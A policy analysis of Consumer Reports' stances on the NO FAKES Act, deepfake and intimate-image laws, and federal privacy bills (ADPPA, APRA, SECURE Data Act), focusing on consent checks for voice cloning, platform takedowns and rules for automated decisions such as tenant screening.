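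The bill's rules on licenses still leave some risk. They do not require the person to have a lawyer, and Rothman warned that people could agree to broad licenses online without realizing it. After a license expires, a company may also keep using a replica it made while the license was in effect. The rules do not apply where a union contract covers digital replicas, so performers under those contracts depend on what their union negotiates.

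CR's objection about toolmakers still applies. A toolmaker is liable only if its product is designed mainly to copy "a specifically identified individual" without permission, has little other commercial purpose, or is marketed for such copying. Software that clones any voice a customer uploads is not designed to copy one specific person, and it has other commercial uses, such as narration and dubbing. The makers of the four products without consent checks in CR's study would therefore probably avoid liability unless they advertised them for unauthorized copying.

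This gap matters most for the scams CR described to senators. The bill's rule against unauthorized replicas appears to cover only replicas made available to the public, and a call to one grandmother is private. Even if the rule covered the call, she would have to find the caller, who may be in another country. The toolmaker is much easier to find, but the safe harbor would usually protect it.

States could fill some of the gap. The bill overrides state claims over voice and likeness in replicas that are part of an "expressive work", but it leaves in place state laws on sexual and election-related replicas. It also preserves state claims that existed on January 2, 2025, including those against toolmakers. A fraudulent phone call may not count as an expressive work, so states might still be able to pass new laws against cloning software used for scams. For songs and videos, as Rothman noted,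 the cutoff favors states such as California and Tennessee that acted early.

CR's documented position concerns the 2025 version of the bill. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) does not list CR among the endorsers. By CR's 2025 criteria, the new bill deserves more support than the old one, but CR would still have reason to ask for a consent check before a voice is cloned.

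### Supporters and opponents

The bill's endorsers include the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the main Hollywood studios' association, the AFL-CIO (a federation of labor unions), YouTube, TikTok and OpenAI. Performers want a fast remedy because a fake can reach a large audience before a court hears the case. The sponsors' example is "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with cloned voices of Drake and The Weeknd that was played hundreds of thousands of times before streaming services removed it. The National Association of Voice Actors argues that its members make their living from their voices and that AI makes those voices easy to exploit without consent or pay.

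Technology companies have their own reasons to support the bill. A platform that removes material promptly would no longer risk a large damages award. Robertson (2026) reported in *US deepfake legislation would expand safe harbor, takedown system* that the May revision widened the platforms' protection. Rothman had already argued that the 2025 changes mostly met the demands of companies such as Google and did little for the people depicted. Record labels also gain, because the bill lets a label with an exclusive contract sue over a fake of its artist.

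The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed the revised bill the day before the committee voted. Its main concern is the title of Mullin (2026), *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*. The bill's text gives some support to this concern, despite its exceptions for those kinds of speech. A platform that reasonably but wrongly believes a video is not a replica owes only actual damages. A platform that recognizes a replica but reasonably believes it is parody does not get this protection, so removing the video is safer. The fingerprint rule could have a similar effect, since an identical clip that someone reposts to criticize it would still match.

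RIAA had already argued that the bill protects free expression and reduces litigation. The fingerprint rule is also narrower than a general upload filter. It requires a near-certain match to one specific file, so a longer news report that includes part of the clip would probably stay up.

CR shares the EFF's worry about wrongful removals but thinks amendments can deal with it. Which of them is right depends largely on how often people who lose lawful posts would use the counter-notice. The notary requirement makes CR's view harder to defend. Congress could improve the bill by accepting electronic signatures and protecting platforms that make a reasonable judgment about parody. With both changes, singers could still get obvious fakes removed.

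The Judiciary Committee approved the bill on June 18, 2026 (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The vote was unanimous (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). On September 30, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked Blackburn's attempt to pass it on the Senate floor. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) described the block as part of a long dispute between the two over how to regulate AI.

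### Intimate images and AI scams

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, helps people get online platforms to remove intimate images published without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Brookman told senators that such images were by far the most common use of deepfake technology, and he described students making them of classmates. His account of existing law listed state bans on sexual deepfakes but not the new federal act, so the testimony does not show whether CR supported it.

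The two measures could conflict. Rothman warned that a broad license under the NO FAKES Act might count as consent to intimate replicas that the person never specifically approved. The committee's signature rule reduces this risk for adults, but a clause requiring separate consent for intimate images would address it directly.

On scams, CR has asked for stronger enforcement more than for new offenses, because fraud is already illegal whether or not the caller uses AI. The FTC bill it has most clearly backed is the Consumer Protection and Recovery Act, which is not about AI. At a 2021 House subcommittee hearing on the bill, CR's Anna Laitin testified in favor of restoring the agency's old refund power. That power would help when the FTC can find the scammer and the money, which is often difficult when the criminals are overseas.

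CR also wants clear labels on AI-generated content and has supported a Federal Communications Commission proposal to require AI-generated calls to include a disclosure at the start. About 50,000 consumers signed CR's petition supporting the proposal. Legitimate businesses would probably follow such a rule, but a scammer pretending to be someone's grandson in jail would not. A check before the software clones the grandson's voice would be more useful against that scam than a label.

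## From support to opposition: federal privacy bills with rules on algorithms

The House Energy and Commerce Committee has worked on three major privacy bills since 2022, and each would have overridden many state laws. CR's response depended on what consumers would get in exchange. It applauded the committee's approval of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) in 2022. In April 2024 it said the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) was too weak to justify overriding state laws, and that June it told the committee to strengthen the bill significantly or abandon it. In April 2026 it said the SECURE Data Act "falls far short of protecting the privacy of American consumers".

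### Data minimization and the 2022 bill

All three bills have a rule called data minimization, but the name covers two very different rules. The strict version, which CR recommends, ties a company's use of data to what the customer asked for. The loose version lets the company collect whatever data it needs for purposes it chooses itself and discloses in a privacy policy.

The choice affects automated decisions because it limits the data companies can use in the software. Under the strict version, a landlord could use an applicant's income and rental history but would struggle to justify buying a record of her online shopping. Under the loose version, a landlord that disclosed its use of shopping records to judge reliability would only have to show that the records were relevant and reasonably necessary for that purpose.

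ADPPA used the strict version, barred companies from using personal data to discriminate, and required large companies to assess their algorithms for harm. When the committee approved the bill in July 2022, Consumer Reports said the new text included many of its recommendations. Brookman called the bill "considerably stronger today than it was a month ago" and said CR would press for more changes. CR's support was conditional, but it did not object to preemption in its statement.

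Preemption would have displaced fewer state protections in 2022 than in later years. California had the only comprehensive state privacy law in effect, and ADPPA expressly preserved some other state protections. These included Illinois's law on biometric data and Californians' right to sue over data breaches, according to Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). ADPPA never became law, according to National Law Review's *New Bipartisan Federal Privacy Proposal Unveiled* (2024), and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023.

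### APRA's April 2024 draft

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, led the Senate and House committees responsible for privacy. They released the first draft of APRA on April 7, 2024. The draft borrowed much of ADPPA's text, including strict data minimization, but listed fifteen other permitted purposes, such as market research and defending against lawsuits.

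The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024) had broad rules on algorithms, covering any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision-making" using personal data. If a national landlord's software gave a rental applicant a low score and a leasing agent turned her down after seeing it, the draft would have covered the software even though the agent made the final decision.

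APRA would have barred the landlord from using the applicant's data to discriminate by race or another protected trait. She could have opted out of the software before the decision. If the landlord had at least $250 million in annual revenue and held data on enough people, it would also have had to assess the software. *How APRA could affect AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that companies would have had to describe the software's design and training data and show what they were doing to prevent bias in access to housing.

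The draft's definition of personal data excluded information that an employer collected from job applicants and used only for their applications. An employer whose hiring software scored résumés using only this information would probably not have been subject to the algorithm rules, although the draft left state laws protecting employees in place.

Brookman had four objections to the algorithm rules, which he set out in an op-ed attached to Consumer Reports' *Discussion Draft of the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA)* (2024), a letter to the House committee:

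- Companies had to audit their algorithms for bias and for harm to minors, but not for other harms. Software that confused the applicant with a stranger who had been evicted could pass a bias audit if it made such mistakes equally often for every group.
- Companies could withhold anything they considered confidential as well as trade secrets. A landlord might use this exception to keep an embarrassing error rate from the public.
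- Companies did not have to tell people that they had lost an opportunity because of an algorithm, or explain why. The rejected applicant might never learn that the score was the reason.
- The draft did not define the opt-out or say what would replace the software. The FTC could issue informal guidance on this but not binding rules.

The fourth objection is especially strong. If the applicant opted out, the landlord might review her application by hand, but it might also take two weeks and rent the apartment to someone else. Brookman pointed out that older federal credit laws rely on notice, explanations and appeals rather than opt-outs. Those would help the applicant more, because she could find out about the mistaken eviction record and have it corrected.

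A company could reasonably defend part of the secrecy rule. If a landlord published exactly how its software worked, applicants could learn to manipulate their scores, and a competitor could copy the software. But an exception for trade secrets already addresses most of that concern, so a second exception for whatever the company calls confidential is much harder to justify.

CR's larger complaint was about online advertising. Brookman could not tell whether the draft banned targeted ads or allowed them. It treated records of a person's activity across websites as sensitive, which seemed to rule out using them for targeted ads, but it also gave people a right to opt out of such ads. He also noted that the draft let companies apply a new privacy policy to data they had already collected after offering an opt-out, while existing law required express permission.

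CR still praised the draft's protections against discrimination, and Brookman called individuals' right to sue "a vital provision". But sixteen states had passed comprehensive privacy laws by then, and CR thought some of them were considerably stronger than APRA in places. It told the committee that the draft was not strong enough to justify overriding the state laws, and offered to suggest new language.

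### The June draft

Later drafts weakened the rules on algorithms. A May version let a large company choose between an independent audit and yearly internal assessments, according to the *American Privacy Rights Act cheat sheet*, a summary of that draft. CR wants both kinds of testing. In June the drafters removed the section on civil rights and algorithms, a week before the committee was due to vote.

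The rejected renter would have lost the bill's ban on discriminatory uses of her data and the landlord's duty to assess its software. The ban partly duplicated federal law, which already prohibits housing discrimination. But, as Tech Policy Press' *US Congress Must Restore Fairness Protections to Privacy Bill* argued, that law is poorly enforced and people find it hard to hold anyone accountable. Losing the assessment would have been worse, because a renter who sees only her own rejection has little chance of proving that the software treats a whole group unfairly, while a company that tests thousands of scores can find out whether it does.

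On June 24, CR wrote to the committee again. In that letter, *Upcoming Markup of the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA)* (2024), Brookman and Schwartz objected first to the removal of the civil rights section. They pointed out that both parties had included such protections in earlier bills, and that states were copying ADPPA's language into their own laws. They also objected to a new exemption for retargeting, in which a shopper who looks at a pair of shoes on one site then sees ads for them elsewhere. CR described retargeting as the main form of targeted advertising online.

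In the letter, CR asked the committee to fix these problems or stop work on the bill. CR doubted that APRA could pass in the time left, and feared that a committee vote for a weak text would make that text the starting point for later bills and state lobbying. Other consumer advocates were just as critical. A senior attorney at the National Consumer Law Center (2024) called the June draft "worse than no bill", partly because it could override state laws on tenant screening.

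The committee canceled the vote, and APRA lapsed in January 2025. CR avoided the precedent it had feared, but the next bill was weaker anyway. Republicans on the committee formed their own working group and used state laws such as Kentucky's as their model, so the next negotiation did not start from ADPPA even though APRA had been stopped. CR could not have known this in June 2024, and a committee vote for the weakened APRA might not have led to a stronger bill either.

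### The SECURE Data Act

Representative John Joyce of Pennsylvania and eight other Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act, H.R. 8413, in April 2026. It would give people rights to see, correct and delete their data and to opt out of its sale, but individuals could not sue under it. According to the law firm Hunton, it would apply mainly to companies with at least $25 million in annual revenue that handle data on more than 200,000 people.

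The bill uses the loose version of data minimization, which lets a company collect what is reasonably necessary for each purpose it has disclosed. The company needs consent to use the data for an incompatible new purpose. Consumer Reports objected that this limits collection only to the uses a company lists in its privacy policy. The California Privacy Protection Agency made a similar complaint and added that the bill doesn't limit how long companies can keep data.

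The rule on automated decisions is very narrow. Before making such a decision, a company must tell the person that it will use automated means and explain how to opt out. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026) applies this rule only to decisions made with "no human review, involvement, oversight, or intervention". The leasing agent who looked at the renter's score was involved in the decision, so the landlord would not have to give the renter notice or a way to opt out.

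A landlord could avoid the rule by having an employee click to approve each rejection. CR's Gedye had warned state legislators about this kind of exemption. The rule's supporters could argue that fully automated decisions are the most worrying and that a person can catch the software's mistakes. A person can do so if they have the time, information and authority to overrule the score, but the bill requires none of these.

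If no employee were involved, the renter would get a notice before the decision and a chance to opt out. The bill does not say what the landlord must do after an opt-out, and it gives her no right to an explanation if she is rejected. It also covers only denials of housing, jobs and health care, so a landlord whose software doubled the renter's deposit would not have to tell her. The bill exempts most health care providers. It also excludes people acting "in a commercial or employment context" from its definition of a consumer, and a court would have to decide whether that leaves job applicants with any protection.

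The bill bars companies from processing data in violation of federal discrimination law, but it forbids the FTC from enforcing that clause. The FTC would have to pass complaints to another agency with the power to act. State attorneys general could apparently still sue, but they and the FTC would have to give a company 45 days to fix any violation before suing under the bill. A landlord that corrected its software in time and promised not to repeat the violation would face no penalty under the bill for the renters it had already rejected.

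Many landlords buy scores from a screening company instead of producing their own. The Fair Credit Reporting Act already requires landlords to tell applicants when they reject them because of a screening company's report, and it lets applicants dispute mistakes. Under APRA, companies that followed the Fair Credit Reporting Act would have counted as complying with APRA's "related provisions", but it was unclear whether these included the algorithm assessment. The SECURE Data Act exempts data that screening companies collect or disclose in work covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Because the exemption applies to the data, it may also exempt landlords who rely on purchased reports from the new notice and opt-out rules.

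CR's statement on the bill mentions none of these limits on the automated decision rule. Apart from preemption, it lists eight faults, including weak enforcement, exemptions for health care and finance, and the lack of universal opt-outs, which let people refuse data sales on every website at once through a browser setting. CR called the bill a "substantial retreat" from ADPPA and APRA, a criticism that could extend to the treatment of algorithms. Its 2024 recommendations also imply an objection, since they cover software that helps a person decide.

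Other groups directly criticized the bill's treatment of algorithms. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organizations, argued in its *Leadership Conference Letter to Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Subcommittee* (2026) that the bill would allow algorithmic discrimination and biased automated decisions. In *America Needs a Strong Privacy Law. The SECURE Data Act Isn't It*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), CR's partner on a model state privacy law, went further than CR's statement and called the bill worse than any privacy law it had evaluated.

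### One national rule or many state laws

The main disagreement is over whether a weaker national rule is better than strong protection in some states and none in others. The best case for a national rule came from Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday. At the June 2026 hearing, Goodloe counted 22 states with comprehensive privacy laws (*Testimony of Kate Goodloe*, 2026). All 22 let people see and delete their data and opt out of its sale, 21 let them correct it, and 19 let them opt out of some automated profiling. The bill would extend these rights to the other 28 states.

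Goodloe also argued that the state laws are drifting apart. They share a basic structure, except for California's, but legislatures have amended them at least 29 times. A large company can pay lawyers to follow the changes more easily than a small one can. The bill is also stronger than California's law in some respects. For example, it would require companies to get consent before using sensitive data, while California only lets people opt out of certain uses.

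Estimates of the state laws' cost are less convincing. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce told the subcommittee that a patchwork of laws could cost the economy as much as $1 trillion, including $200 billion for small businesses, according to Hendrix's transcript. Watts did not say what period this covered, and the figure does not show how much a single federal law would save. Most small businesses would fall below the federal bill's thresholds, so they would save the most if it also freed them from state rules, but their customers could then lose their rights under state law without gaining any under the federal law.

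CR says a federal law that overrides state laws must be significantly stronger than those the states are passing. Brookman's main reason was that Congress is slow. Senator Fritz Hollings proposed an online privacy law nearly 25 years before APRA, and Congress had still not passed a comprehensive one, while California was improving its law every year. If a federal law turned out to have a loophole, states could no longer close it, and consumers might wait decades for Congress to act.

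California's privacy agency described what people would lose under the SECURE Data Act. Twelve states require companies to honor universal opt-outs, but the bill would only order a three-year study of them. More than 280,000 Californians have used a state website that sends a deletion request to every registered data broker, and the agency said the bill would eliminate it. California also requires companies to assess risky uses of personal data in advance and review the assessments at least every three years. Most other states with privacy laws require similar assessments. The bill does not require them, and the agency warned that the bill would stop states from doing so.

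The bill's text supports this warning, because it overrides any state law that "relates to the provisions of this Act". A state rule requiring landlords to test screening software would probably relate to the bill's rule on automated decisions, even though that rule covers few such decisions. A narrow federal rule could therefore leave a renter with less protection than if Congress said nothing about automated decisions.

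The rights to see, correct and delete data would be a real improvement for people in states with no privacy law, who go without them every year there is no federal law. CR's statement gives this little weight. But CR has the better argument on algorithms. People in those states would gain almost nothing on automated decisions, because most companies could avoid the rules by keeping a person involved, while people in California and other states could lose required assessments. Goodloe said a federal law should be "worthy of preemption" and should not weaken existing state protections, and the bill does not meet that standard either.

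Congress could set uniform national rules for access, correction and deletion, where the states mostly agree, and leave states free to regulate automated decisions, where they are still experimenting. Companies would still face different state rules on screening and hiring software, so they would get only part of the certainty they want. CR would probably still object to the weak data minimization rule and the lack of universal opt-outs.

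LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) still listed the SECURE Data Act as pending in committee in late August, and no committee vote had been reported by early December. The bill will almost certainly lapse when this Congress ends. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said at the hearing that a compromise was still possible if it resembled ADPPA and APRA, which he noted had included "algorithmic accountability measures".
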